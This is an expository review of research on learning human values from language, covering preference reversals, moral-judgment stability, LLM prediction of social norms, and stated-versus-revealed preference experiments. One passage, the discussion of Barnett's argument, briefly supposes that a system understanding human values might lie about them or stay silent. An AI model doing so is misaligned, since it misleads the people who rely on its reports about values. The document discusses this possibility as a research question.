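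General statements such as "I value honesty" come closest to naming a person's values, but they settle very few decisions. Someone who says this may refuse to lie on a tax form and still lie happily to keep a birthday party secret. Her statement doesn't list the exceptions or show how much unkindness she would accept for the sake of honesty.

### Whether alignment is possible without language

LaCroix (2022), in *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*, argues that language is necessary for robust value alignment, meaning that a machine's values match a person's as closely as the stakes demand. The argument has four premises:

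1. Principal-agent problems are mainly problems of unequal information. They arise when one party, the principal, delegates a task to another, the agent, as a car owner does with a mechanic.
2. Aligning an AI system with human values has the same structure as a principal-agent problem.
3. Closing a gap in information requires some way of transferring information, and a more complex gap requires a more powerful one.
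4. Language is uniquely powerful in this respect, because people can combine a limited stock of words into an unlimited number of new sentences.

The first two premises imply that alignment is mainly a problem of missing information. All four together imply that complex cases of alignment require language.

LaCroix supports the first premise with a result from economics. A principal who knew everything the agent knew could write a contract that made even a selfish agent do exactly what the principal wanted, so conflicting values would cause no trouble. Shared values, however, don't guarantee success. If Alice thinks of a number and she and her assistant both win a prize if the assistant guesses it, their interests are identical, but the assistant will probably guess wrong.

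LaCroix rejects the objection that inverse reinforcement learning can recover values from behaviour without language, arguing that many reward functions fit any behaviour and that behaviour is only a proxy for values. The theorems on identifiability support this, although LaCroix goes too far in saying that the method assumes optimal behaviour, since the Boltzmann model allows for mistakes. LaCroix's most persuasive argument is that language would be much faster even if behaviour were a good guide, and that in high-stakes cases nobody can wait for enough examples. If Alice has a nut allergy, she can say so in five words, but an assistant that had to learn it from her lunches might first serve her nuts.

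Language is better than the alternatives because it is faster, but that doesn't make it necessary. In principle, twenty choices between pairs of pictures can single out one possibility in a million, so a simple channel can close a complex gap given enough time. The third premise is therefore doubtful. LaCroix seems to recognise this, and later in the paper describes language as highly effective "if not necessary".

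A bigger problem with the first premise is that the perfect contract works only if the principal can enforce it and can offer or withhold something the agent wants. A con artist may understand a victim's wishes perfectly and exploit them. LaCroix accepts that contracts need incentives and that information alone causes no action, but these concessions leave much of alignment outside the argument.

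In most of LaCroix's examples, the agent knows something that the principal doesn't, as when the mechanic knows which parts really need replacing. With values, the principal, Alice, has knowledge that the assistant lacks. Her words can give the assistant that knowledge, but they don't show her what the assistant is doing or why.

The argument is stronger as a claim about evidence. Inferring someone's values is by definition a problem of missing information, and language is the quickest way to supply a lot of it, though Alice can only report what she knows about herself.

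LaCroix also draws on child development. Children help others from about 14 months but start making categorical moral judgments at around three, as their language becomes more complex. This fits the view that simple alignment needs little language and complex alignment needs more. However, many other abilities develop between those ages, so the timing is weak evidence that language is responsible.

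### Computing a reward from free speech

A learner can get a lot out of language without understanding much of it. In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020) had 104 pairs of people play ten rounds of a game. In each round, one player, the learner, had eight seconds to steer a robot around a screen and collect coloured shapes. Each shape was worth between −10 and 10 points, but only the other player, the teacher, could see the values. In one version, pink squares were worth 8 to 10 points and pink triangles 1 to 3. After each round, the teacher could type whatever they liked to the learner, and the next round had new objects.

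Most rounds (63%) included praise or criticism, 34% included descriptions, and only 6% included remarks about what the learner should have done, such as "Top left would have been better". Teachers tended to begin with descriptions and switch to praise as the learner improved.

The simplest artificial learner, which the researchers call literal, turns these messages into rewards as follows:

1. It splits the message into separate remarks at the punctuation marks.
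2. Standard software scores how positive or negative each remark is, on a scale that runs from −30 to 30.
3. A classifier decides whether the remark is praise or blame, a retrospective instruction, or a description.
4. The learner works out which objects the remark is about. For praise or blame, these are the objects it has just collected. For an instruction, they are the objects in the corner that the teacher named, and for a description, the colours or shapes mentioned.
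5. It adjusts its estimate of what each kind of object is worth so as to explain the score.

The last step is a linear regression:

score = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + noise

Each w is the unknown worth of one kind of object, and each f is that kind's share of what the remark is about. The learner starts by guessing 0 for every w. The remark "The light-blue squares are high valued" scored +13 and concerns only one kind of object, so the estimate for light-blue squares rises to about 12.7.

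Praise is harder to use. The message "Keep it up excellent" scored +17. If the robot had just picked up three pink squares and one yellow circle, the same calculation would put pink squares at about 19.8 and yellow circles at about 6.6. It would credit yellow circles even if picking one up had lost the pair points, and the learner would need further rounds to correct the mistake.

A second version, the pragmatic learner, adds two assumptions about how people talk. If a teacher just says "pink circles", it assumes that pink circles are good, and it lowers its estimates for anything the teacher didn't mention. The third learner is a small neural network, trained on the recorded games to predict the rewards directly from the messages and the robot's actions. Sumers and colleagues then recruited 148 more people to teach the three artificial learners live:

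| Learner | Average share of the highest possible score |
|---|---|
| Literal | 34.7% |
| Neural network | 35.0% |
| Pragmatic | 42.8% |
| Human | 44.3% |

The pragmatic learner performed almost as well as the human learners, even though the humans could also see their scores. Two rough assumptions about conversation raised its score by eight percentage points, so a good part of what the teachers conveyed went beyond the literal meaning of their words. In a separate test on 100 new layouts, the pragmatic learner scored 58.2% after learning only from descriptions, 50.4% after learning only from praise and blame, and 31.7% after learning only from instructions. This is the order one would expect if descriptions carry over best to new cases.

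The game was much easier than learning real values. The researchers gave each teacher a reward function with nine kinds of object, so the teachers knew exactly what they wanted. The teachers also earned a bonus when the learner did well, so they had a strong incentive to be frank.

### When to instruct and when to describe

If descriptions carry over so well, it may seem odd that anyone gives instructions. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, explain the choice by how long the listener will have to act alone. They imagine a guide advising tourists who pick mushrooms. The guide can instruct ("take the spotted red one") or describe ("blue ones are bad"). If the tourist will make H choices before hearing from the guide again, the value of a remark is

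(1/H) × reward from the present choice + (1 − 1/H) × average reward from future choices

When the horizon H is 1, only the present patch matters, and an instruction can name the best mushroom in it. When H is 4, future patches carry three quarters of the weight. The instruction is then useless in patches without spotted red mushrooms, but the description still helps wherever there are blue ones. With a long enough horizon, the best remark may be about a colour that doesn't appear in the present patch.

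In an experiment, 99 participants mostly gave instructions when the tourist was visiting a single patch and mostly gave descriptions when there were more to come. A listener can use this pattern to infer how widely a remark is meant to apply. An instruction suggests that the speaker is thinking about the present case, so the listener shouldn't generalize much from it, while a description suggests that the speaker wants it applied widely. A simulated listener that reasoned this way earned an average of 0.94 points on future patches, compared with 0.79 for one that took the same remarks literally. It did slightly better even than a listener that knew how many patches the tourist would visit, probably because the participants didn't follow the theory exactly.

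Alice's instruction to "order the toast" is therefore weak evidence of what she will want next month, so an assistant that will act alone for a month should ask her to describe what she likes. The same applies to other AI systems as people leave them to work unsupervised for longer.

### Insincerity and the wish to look good

The mushroom experiment also produced some evidence about honesty. Participants could sometimes have led tourists to better mushrooms by exaggerating, for example by saying that spots were worth +2 when they were worth +1. They regularly chose the true description instead, even though it earned less. This is encouraging, but the participants had no reason to hide anything or impress anyone.

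People often describe their own values in ways that make a good impression, a tendency survey researchers call social desirability bias. Alice's remark about toast is an example if she made it to impress her friends. Suppose she would say "toast" to them 95% of the time if she valued toast, and 60% of the time if she valued cake, because she wants to seem healthy. Hearing "toast" then multiplies the odds that she values toast by 0.95/0.60, or about 1.6. A learner that assumed she was equally candid in both cases would expect her to say "toast" only 5% of the time if she valued cake, so it would multiply the odds by 0.95/0.05 = 19.

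An embarrassing answer is much stronger evidence. If Alice admits to her friends that she prefers cake, the odds that she values cake go up by a factor of 0.40/0.05 = 8. Asking her again in front of the same friends adds little, because her wish to impress them affects each answer. It would help more to ask her in private, or when her answer determines what she gets for lunch.

The learner still has to estimate the 60% figure, which will vary with the topic and with who is listening. Flattering answers can also be sincere. Alice may say "toast" because she wants to be someone who eats toast, and then her answer is poor evidence of what she will order but fairly good evidence of what she values.

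### Answers that the question helps to make

Even a sincere person may have no answer ready. In his 1995 article *The Construction of Preference*, Slovic argues that people often construct their preferences when asked for them. The main evidence is that answers depend on how the question describes the options and how people have to reply. Lichtenstein and Slovic later edited a book of the same title that covers three decades of this research.

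The best-known finding is the preference reversal. Many people choose a gamble with a high chance of a small prize over one with a low chance of a large prize, but when asked what each gamble is worth to them, many of the same people put a higher price on the riskier one. Choosing and pricing should give the same ranking, because both are meant to show which gamble the person would rather have. One explanation is that a question about price draws attention to the size of the prize.

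For a learner, this inconsistency is worse than noise because more data doesn't remove it. If Alice picks toast when offered both but would pay more for cake, asking each question a hundred times will only make the contradiction clearer. Somebody has to decide which question comes closer to her values, or whether she has a settled preference. Switching to behaviour doesn't avoid the problem, because choosing is one of the two methods that give conflicting answers.

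Slovic claims that people often construct their preferences on the spot, but some preferences can still be settled in advance. For example, nobody needs to work out whether they would rather keep their house or lose it. The question probably affects people's answers most when the options are unfamiliar or closely matched, and studies that repeat the same moral question support this.

### Moral judgments that change on repetition

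In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two imaginary patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in factors such as how many years of life they would gain and how long they had waited. Participants judged 60 pairs in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs appeared in every session, with the layout shuffled to make them harder to recognise. These choices count as statements because they were hypothetical.

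In the second and larger of two studies, which analysed 52 people, answers to the three easy pairs were at least 99% stable. On the three controversial pairs, 12 to 14% of answers went against the person's own usual choice. These percentages should be judged against a maximum of 50%, even for someone who tossed a coin, because a person's usual choice is by definition the one they make at least half the time. Only five of the 52 people were perfectly consistent on all six pairs.

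People's inconsistent answers don't seem to be due to carelessness. On the controversial pairs, people took longer over answers that broke with their usual choice, in one case 13.7 seconds on average instead of 9.1. Their choices were also less stable when the two patients scored nearly the same under the weights each person seemed to give to the patients' features.

The Boltzmann formula predicts this pattern, in which people waver most when two options are almost equally good. If someone picks the same patient 86% of the time, the formula implies a gap of about 1.8 between the two patients, measured as β times the difference in reward. The wavering is therefore informative, but a survey that asks each question only once can't detect it. Wavering also limits learning from hard cases, where a single answer is least reliable.

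Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to each person's answers in each session. Models of the same person from different sessions gave the same answer on about 80% of all possible pairs, only slightly more than the 73% for models of different people. The method accounts for some of the disagreement between models of the same person, since even when the researchers generated answers from a fixed rule, the models matched on only 89% of pairs.

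*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, followed 404 people over three to five sessions and found that they changed their answers to repeated pairs 6 to 20% of the time on average. People with stable answers tended to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on. Those whose answers and fitted models were both unstable kept using many features and kept changing how much weight they gave each one.

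Either pattern could be a real change of mind. People who came to rely on fewer features may have worked out what mattered to them, or they may have been tired and taking a short cut. An AI system should probably follow the later answers in the first case and the earlier ones in the second. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot distinguish these explanations by looking at choices alone, and also need to ask people for their reasons. This seems right, although people's reasons may be as unstable as their choices.

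The instability also makes systems trained on the answers less accurate. When the researchers trained a separate model on each person's choices, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable one. Predictions for the least stable group also got worse over time in three of four tests. Participants in both studies were members of the public who judged imaginary patients over a couple of weeks. Doctors might therefore be more stable, and anyone might change more over several years.

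### The same word with different meanings

People can also give stable, sincere answers that use the same words but mean different things. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, analysed answers from PRISM, a survey of 1,500 people in 75 countries. Respondents wrote a few sentences about how an AI language model should always behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, followed by a group of requests for helpfulness and friendliness, at 23%.

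Most of those who wanted truth asked only for facts or accuracy. Those who said more wanted quite different things. Some wanted the AI to present all sides and let them decide, while others wanted reliable sources, preferably reflecting expert consensus. A smaller group appealed to science or peer review, and others wanted the truth even when it was unpopular or politically incorrect. On a question where most experts agree and a vocal minority doesn't, an answer that satisfies one of these groups could strike another as evasive or biased. In one recorded conversation, a user who would presumably also say they wanted the truth asked about the safety of Covid vaccines and dismissed the chatbot's correct replies as propaganda.

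The percentages are approximate. When a second person independently classified a tenth of the answers, the agreement between the two was 0.49, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The respondents were all English-speaking online workers, and their answers averaged 40 words, so they mostly wrote down whatever came to mind first. Nobody asked for a forgiving AI, but this hardly shows that people want an unforgiving one.

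The question also had some influence on the answers. People were invited to say whether the AI should behave differently in professional work and in storytelling, and many of those who asked for adaptable behaviour drew that distinction. Some of them might not have thought of it otherwise.

When a statement is vague, a researcher can ask the person a follow-up question, which isn't possible with a log of clicks. For example, a researcher could ask each of the 729 people who asked for truth how a chatbot should answer someone who doubts that a vaccine is safe. Their answers would probably differ far more than their original statements did.

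## What the written record shows about values

The written record is enormous, and survey questions did not shape most of what it contains. Complaints, obituaries, advice columns and restaurant reviews all include judgments about how people ought to behave. But researchers cannot put follow-up questions to whoever wrote an old letter or newspaper article. Writers also had readers to impress, so the record shares some of the insincerity of survey answers.

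### From predicting words to predicting judgments

A language model first learns to predict the next word of a text. At each point it assigns a probability to every possible next word, and training adjusts the model to reduce

loss = −ln P(actual next word | preceding words)

Suppose a story includes the sentence "He read his sister's diary aloud at dinner, and she was furious." A model that gives the last word a probability of 0.05 has a loss of about 3.0 on that word, while one that gives it 0.5 has a loss of about 0.7. Grammar narrows the options only a little. To do much better, the model has to learn that people mind when someone exposes their private writing. Text is full of such reactions, so a model can reduce its loss by learning what people approve of and what they resent, even if nobody has labelled any sentence as a moral judgment.

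Researchers can extract these judgments by comparing probabilities. If a model assigns "is wrong" three times the probability of "is right" after the words "Reading someone's diary", the difference between the two log-probabilities is ln 3, or about 1.1, which can serve as a moral score. *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (2025) compared such scores with two international surveys and found that, on one of them, no model did well in every country. Researchers can also ask a chatbot for a rating, but developers train chatbots on human feedback as well as text, so a chatbot's answers don't come from the written record alone.

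Early projects relied on moral judgments collected for the purpose. In 2020 Hendrycks and colleagues released ETHICS, a benchmark of more than 130,000 examples about justice, duty, virtue, well-being and everyday right and wrong. It concentrated on clear-cut cases, but the models of the time still failed many of the harder ones after training on thousands of examples. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) introduced Delphi, a model that judged actions from short descriptions. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), its developers trained it on 1.75 million human judgments, mostly from educated crowd workers in the United States. Delphi is therefore evidence of what a model can learn from stated judgments, and only indirectly of what ordinary text contains.

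*A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) objected that Delphi's predictions of people's judgments turned into moral prescriptions. The objection is sound, and it applies to the later studies too, because even a perfect prediction of what people would say about an act doesn't show whether they are right.

The written record became much more useful after 2020, when GPT-3 and its successors began to answer moral questions with few or no examples to learn from. Before that, researchers looking for values in text had to read it, count words or pay people to label it.

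### How accurate the predictions are

*AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) compares language models' estimates with 555 Americans' ratings of how appropriate various behaviours are in various situations, such as laughing at a job interview. Each of the 555 combinations of behaviour and situation received about 40 ratings on a scale from 0 to 9. GPT-4.5's estimates of the average ratings explained 89% of the variation between combinations and were off by 0.68 points, a smaller error than any participant's. Three later models were off by 0.76 to 0.87 points, which was still more accurate than at least 98% of the participants.

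The comparison with individuals favours the models, because the researchers asked the models to predict the average but asked the participants for their own ratings, which include personal taste. Strimling and colleagues reply that such ratings are mostly estimates of a shared norm. This is plausible for laughing at a job interview but much less so for abortion. The 89% figure is a better guide to how much the models know than the comparison with individuals.

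Models also do fairly well across countries. In *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026) gave four recent models ten questions from the World Values Survey, on matters such as religion, obedience and national pride, and placed the answers for 40 countries on a two-dimensional map. Countries sit an average of 0.40 units from the map's centre. When the question named a country, the models placed it 0.15 to 0.24 units from its position in the latest survey, compared with 0.49 to 0.62 when no country was named. The models may partly be recalling the survey's results, which have been public for decades.

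Predicting individuals is much harder. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) gave four models a person's age, sex, education and similar details, and asked how that person had answered a survey question. It compared the models with a table of the most common answers among real people with the same details. On American social attitudes, the best models only matched the table's accuracy. On values in 63 countries, they were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate. The table had the advantage of being built from real answers to the same questions, which aren't available for questions no survey has asked. Still, a model given a person's age and home town can roughly predict what similar people think, but very little about that person's own views.

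The models also exaggerated the differences between groups. Political leaning explained about 1.5% of the variation in confidence in banks among real Americans, but up to 67% in the models' answers. The larger models stereotyped at least as much as the smallest one. Models exaggerate in other ways too. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes work on the Moral Machine, an experiment about whom a self-driving car should spare. Larger models agreed closely with people overall, but almost always gave the same answer where people were divided.

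These studies compare verdicts, but a value is something a person would cite as a reason. Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, looked at the reasons. Two groups of people, 125 and 742 in number, and five models from 2024 and 2025 read about a doctor who either kept quiet about fraudulent billing or reported it. They rated the doctor's character and motives on a scale from 1 to 6. The table shows how the ratings changed when the doctor reported the fraud, using the smaller group of people:

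| Rating | People | Range across five models |
|---|---|---|
| Good moral character | +1.23 | +0.62 to +2.61 |
| Sense of duty | +2.55 | +0.62 to +4.95 |
| Wish to help others | −0.01 | +0.65 to +3.52 |
| Self-interest | −0.80 | −3.07 to −0.31 |
| Wish to harm a colleague | +0.66 | −0.38 to +0.49 |

People thought better of the doctor who reported the fraud because they saw a sense of duty, though they also suspected some hostility. The models judged the doctor similarly but saw the doctor as kinder. If it turned out that the doctor had reported a rival out of spite, people who already suspected as much might hardly change their view, while a model might change its view a lot. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) found some evidence of this kind of problem in 20 scenarios. How closely a model matched people's judgments of the original scenarios only partly predicted how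 closely it matched the shifts in those judgments when the context changed.

### The argument that values are made of language

Some alignment researchers argue that text is close to a direct source of values, because people learn their values from language in the first place. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Much of the brain learns by predicting what it will see and hear, including speech, in much the same way as a language model learns by predicting text.
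2. Inborn rewards such as food and warmth settle little about how to live once a person has enough of both.
3. People fill the gap with concepts such as honesty and loyalty, which they learn mostly from what others say and write.
4. These concepts come to motivate people, partly because parents and friends praise those who live up to them.
5. A model trained on the same kind of language should therefore form much the same concepts.

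This would explain why a book or a conversation can change what someone values, and why most people's values resemble those of the people around them. The neuroscience is speculative, as the argument's proponents admit, and the second step seems the weakest. Inborn drives probably include attachment to other people and a wish for status, which persist even when people are well fed. Toddlers also help others before language can have taught them much about why they should.

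Another objection is that how often a value appears in writing depends partly on how well it spreads. People may repeat a slogan because it is catchy or because it shows which side they are on, while someone who is quietly fond of their garden rarely publishes anything about it. A learner that treated repetition as a measure of importance would overrate the slogan.

Even if the argument is right, it shows only that text can teach a model what honesty is and that people generally admire it. It does not show that text can teach a model how much honesty Alice would give up to spare a friend's feelings, because that varies from person to person. The results of Chen and colleagues fit this limit well, since the models reproduced the overall spread of answers reasonably well but could not identify who gave which answer.

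### Knowing what people value and acting on it

In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares describes an older worry that a machine will act as programmed, and that its program may fit human intentions badly. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the example of wishing for your mother to be out of a burning building, which a genie might grant by throwing her out of it. The wish leaves out her health and many other things you care about but wouldn't think to list.

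Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argues that GPT-4 made it look easier to build a system that reports what people value, so that people can use it to look up whether an outcome is good or bad. The claim does not cover whether a system understands human values without reporting them, or whether it cares about bringing good outcomes about. GPT-4 gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and usually did what its users meant, so Barnett thought it was on the way to judging outcomes about as well as an average person. Barnett concludes that Yudkowsky, Soares and their colleague Rob Bensinger should think alignment somewhat easier than they had before.

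They reply, in Barnett's summary, that they always expected an advanced AI to understand human values, and that the hard part was making it care about them. This is right about motivation, but it is not an objection to using text as evidence. If a system can learn what people value by reading, the text must contain that information, whatever the system does with it.

Barnett notes that a system that merely understands values might lie about them or stay silent. A model's answers are therefore evidence about people's values only if they match what the model has learned. The surest way for researchers to test this is to compare the model's answers with people's own.

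The other issue is how accurate the answers need to be. Models can answer thousands of questions in an afternoon, which makes them more useful than critics suggested when they pointed out that anyone could already get human-level moral judgment by phoning a stranger. A more serious criticism is that fairly good judgment may not be good enough for a powerful system. A system that searches for whatever a model rates most highly will tend to find actions the model overrates. GPT-4.5 rated running in one's own room at 8.03 for appropriateness, while people gave it 5.15, and it rated reading in class at 5.29, while people gave it 7.89. An assistant that relied on GPT-4.5's ratings would choose running in one's room over reading in class, the reverse of how people ranked them.

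The written record contains enough information to predict what most people would say about most ordinary cases, but predictions about the unusual cases that a powerful system might seek out are much less certain.

### Where more text would help

Crime novels, war reports and court records describe cruelty at length, and murder is far more common in writing than in most people's lives. A learner that took frequency as a sign of approval would conclude that people strongly favour murder. Learning to predict text offers some protection against this mistake, because grief, an investigation or a trial usually follows the murder, and the model has to learn to expect them. More text helps, especially if it includes people's reactions. But a model also learns to continue a murderer's diary in the murderer's voice, so however much text it has learned from, whoever asks it for a judgment has to specify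 whose judgment they want.

Fiction also misrepresents milder behaviour. All four models in the study by Strimling and colleagues overrated kissing at the movies, by 1.5 to 3 points. The researchers suggest that books and films dwell on the romance and leave out the people sitting behind the couple. Training on more films would probably increase the error.

Other values are too obvious to write down. Hardly anyone has written that they would rather their mother left a burning building by the stairs than fell from it. A model may still infer this from the horror in stories where somebody falls, but it has less evidence when people rarely violate the norm. Few people bother to write that it is fine to read a hymn in church. People rated reading in church at 6.4 out of 9, and three of the four models put it 1.5 to 4.1 points too low. Strimling and colleagues think the participants had hymns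 and scripture in mind, while the models treated reading as a solitary activity that might disturb the service.

Even when a writer has a value in mind, the text may only hint at it. *Perils and opportunities in using large language models in psychological research* (2024) notes that trained readers often disagree about which moral values a social media post expresses. More text would help only slowly, because each new page is likely to leave out the same things as the last, so it would usually be quicker to ask people what they value.

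Who writes the additional text matters a great deal for groups who write little. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026) found larger errors in countries with lower internet use and lower incomes. But neither factor explained more than 27% of the variation in error between countries, so other factors must also contribute. In the study by Daryani and colleagues, the five countries with the largest errors included Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, where people write a great deal, while Iran had the smallest error. Perhaps the models learned about East Asia largely from what outsiders wrote in English.

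Older models erased many of the differences between countries. *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (2025) found that the models it tested made moral views look more uniform and more liberal than surveys do. On sex before marriage, the variance between countries was 0.219 in the World Values Survey and 0.008 in the answers of GPT-2 Large, a model from 2019. The models Daryani and colleagues tested mostly preserved such differences, so better models and more text have probably helped. More text by members of a neglected group would help further, though the members who write are often richer and better educated than the rest. More text about the group by outsiders could make a model more confident in the outsiders' view.

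A model trained only on text from an age that accepted slavery would probably predict that most readers accepted it too, and it might be right about those readers. More text of the same kind would only strengthen the prediction. Text by enslaved people would be far more informative, but their owners and the law often prevented them from learning to write.

A record that covers many periods at least shows that values change. *ProgressGym* (Qiu et al., 2024) brings together nine centuries of text and 18 language models based on historical writing. It proposes that AI systems should learn how moral views have developed, so that they don't simply adopt present blind spots. One of its tasks is to predict the next change. More text from different centuries would help with this, but somebody would still have to decide which changes were improvements.

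Current models are also poor at representing change. Daryani and colleagues identified ten countries whose values had moved in a clear direction since about 1999, and the typical model captured only about half of the movement. Six other countries had reversed direction, and the four models reproduced the reversal in only four of 24 cases. The study also reports that the models' representation of a country was 4.5 to 7 years behind the latest survey on average. That figure is less reliable, because the method matched each answer to the closest past survey, so random error could make a model look out of date but never ahead. The lag was 0.7 to 1 survey, while picking one of a country's three or four surveys at random would give a lag of 1 to 1.5 surveys.

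Machines wrote some recent text, which creates a different problem. An article by a language model mostly repeats what the model learned from earlier text, so a learner that counts it as new evidence makes the same mistake as one that counts Alice's Sunday cake as three separate decisions. Using text from several models doesn't solve this, because the models tend to make the same errors. Strimling and colleagues found correlations of 0.29 to 0.60 between the errors of different models.

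Errors can also build up. Suppose each new model adds an error b of its own, and a share m of its training text comes from the previous model and carries that model's error. After many generations the total error approaches

b / (1 − m)

Wu and Dreher's models overrated the wish to help others by 1.13 points on average. If each new generation of models added the same error, and half of all text about whistleblowers came from the previous generation, the total error would approach 2.26 points on a scale that runs only from 1 to 6. Collecting more text would help only if it raised the share written by people, so records of who wrote what may be more useful than another billion pages. Qiu and colleagues also include a task about the feedback loop between human and AI values. If people read enough about selfless whistleblowers, they may come to see whistleblowers that way too, and a new survey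 would then no longer reveal the models' original error.

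## Statements and choices tested against each other

An assistant could learn what Alice likes for lunch from a month of her receipts or from a paragraph she writes about food. One way to compare the two is to see which better predicts her next order. Two economists have run much the same comparison with gambles.

### Predicting the next choice

Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, asked 267 American adults to choose between two lotteries in each of 13 pairs. They then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose between similar lotteries for them. They had to spend at least a minute writing and could look back at their choices. The agent's choice could determine their bonus, which gave them a reason to write helpful instructions. Finally, they made the same kind of choice in 13 new pairs, without knowing that the researchers would compare these choices with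 the AI's.

The researchers gave copies of Claude Opus 4.5, a language model, different information about each person and had them predict the new choices:

| What the agent received | New choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that an AI wrote from the 13 choices | 73% |
| The 13 choices themselves | 74% |

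An agent that knew nothing about the person still did better than chance, partly because some lotteries were plainly better than the ones they were paired with. The instructions added six points and the choices added nine. A standard economic model of attitudes to risk, fitted to the same 13 choices, reached 75%, so the agent was probably using most of the information it could get from them.

Just two choices predicted as well as the written instructions if they came from the harder pairs or from pairs designed to expose common inconsistencies. Two choices from the easy pairs reached only 68%, which fits Laidlaw and Russell's point that obvious decisions reveal little.

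A three-point lead is small, though. The agent with the choices and the agent with the instructions made different predictions in about a quarter of cases. There were only two lotteries to choose from, so one agent had to be right each time they disagreed, and a three-point lead means the agent with the choices was right in about 56% of these cases. Choices worked better for 46% of the participants and instructions for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. Some of these individual results must be due to luck, since a single lottery out of 13 could decide them.

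The participants couldn't tell which source served them better. When Ellis and Huang asked them to pick one of the two agents to act for them, 56% of those for whom the choice made a difference picked the better one, which is statistically no better than guessing. Most people picked the agent they expected to do at least as well as the other, so the wrong picks came mainly from wrong expectations. An assistant therefore can't determine whether to go by what Alice says or what she orders just by asking her.

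When the agent had both sources and they pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the written instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4, a model from OpenAI, 49%. The main results were otherwise similar for the two models.

### Why the instructions fell short

The problem seems to lie in what people wrote rather than in the use of words, because instructions that Claude wrote from each person's 13 choices predicted about as well as the choices did. Claude's instructions were also much longer, averaging 1,546 characters compared with 239 for the participants'. People wrote far more often about the "highest" prize and the "chance" of winning, while Claude wrote far more often about expected value, the average payout of a lottery.

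Ellis and Huang conclude that people find it difficult to articulate their preferences. The people whose choices were hardest to summarise also lost the most by writing instructions. Many people who prefer $30 for certain to an 80% chance of $40 also prefer a 20% chance of $40 to a 25% chance of $30. Expected utility theory, the standard economic account of rational choice under risk, rules out this switch because the second pair of options is the first with both chances divided by four.

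In the first round of lotteries, each participant had four chances to show an inconsistency of this general kind. Among people who showed none, the instructions and the choices predicted about equally well. Each inconsistency lowered the accuracy of the instructions by 4.1 points and the accuracy of the choices by 2.6. This makes sense if people can easily write down a rule such as "take the higher average" but struggle to describe a taste that changes when a prize is no longer certain.

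Other explanations also fit. Some people may have known how they chose but not bothered to explain it for a small bonus. Others may have had no settled preference to describe, as Slovic's work on constructed preferences suggests. Claude's instructions can't distinguish these cases because they only restate the choices and contain nothing about what people knew of themselves. Writing good instructions isn't easy for a machine either. Those GPT-5.4 wrote from the same choices predicted only 71%, no better than people's own, though GPT-5.4 reached 74% when it used Claude's.

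The design of the experiment also favours choices. The researchers made the new pairs of lotteries similar to the old ones: they multiplied the prizes in two pairs by ten, slightly altered five others, and kept the pattern of the remaining six, which test for inconsistencies, but changed the probabilities. Someone who chose from a considered view of risk in the first round would probably choose the same way in the second, but so would someone who chose from a dislike of arithmetic. The test credits the earlier choices in both cases. If someone writes that she wants the higher average and then avoids every gamble, the test counts her instructions as wrong, although she might later wish she had followed them.

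Suppose that Alice eats cake on nine days out of ten and asks her assistant to order toast. If the test is what she eats next month, her receipts will predict correctly 90% of the time and her request 10%. If the test is whether she is glad that evening about what she ate, those scores could easily be reversed. Ellis and Huang acknowledge that when short-sightedness or a wish to look good makes a person's words differ from their choices, nobody may know what their true preferences are.

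Lotteries for a few dollars probably tempt or embarrass few people. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people describe their own choices poorly, but much weaker evidence that choices are a better guide to values than statements.

### Showing and telling

Experiments on teaching avoid this difficulty, because the researchers decide in advance what is valuable. Sumers, Ho and Griffiths (2020), in *Show or Tell?*, used a version of the game in which a learner steers a robot around a screen to collect coloured shapes and a teacher knows what each shape is worth. Some teachers sent typed messages after each round, while others replayed the round themselves as the learner watched. Some could see the colours and shapes on the learner's screen, while others saw only how many points each object was worth. The table shows the average final scores of the 164 pairs, out of a possible 186:

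| Method of teaching | Teacher saw colours and shapes | Teacher saw only the points |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | 100 | 59 |
| Demonstration | 98 | 105 |

Messages from teachers who couldn't see the colours and shapes didn't help learners, who averaged 59, the same as people who played the game with no teacher. These teachers couldn't say that pink circles were good, because they didn't know which objects were pink. They wrote things like "top left corner is the best", which helped little in the next round. Demonstrations worked just as well when the teacher couldn't see the colours, since the learner could see them.

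Something similar could happen between Alice and her assistant. If she asks for a "light" lunch, meaning one with few calories, and the assistant takes her to mean a small one, repeating the request won't help. But the assistant could notice its mistake if it watches her choose a large salad over a small slice of quiche.

Demonstrations are imprecise. When a teacher collects a pink circle, the learner cannot tell whether its colour, its shape or the combination makes it valuable. Learners who watched demonstrations tended to conclude that circles in general were good. Only learners who received messages from a teacher with the same view gave the right weight to the most valuable combination of colour and shape.

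This precision seems to matter more as tasks get harder. Yu, Goodman and Mu (2023), in *Characterizing tradeoffs between teaching via language and demonstrations in multi-agent systems*, trained pairs of neural networks on a similar problem. One network taught the other by sending either a message in a code the pair had developed, or two examples of good choices among three objects. With three colours and three shapes, the examples worked better in situations new to the pair. With more colours and shapes, the messages worked better, and the examples became less and less useful.

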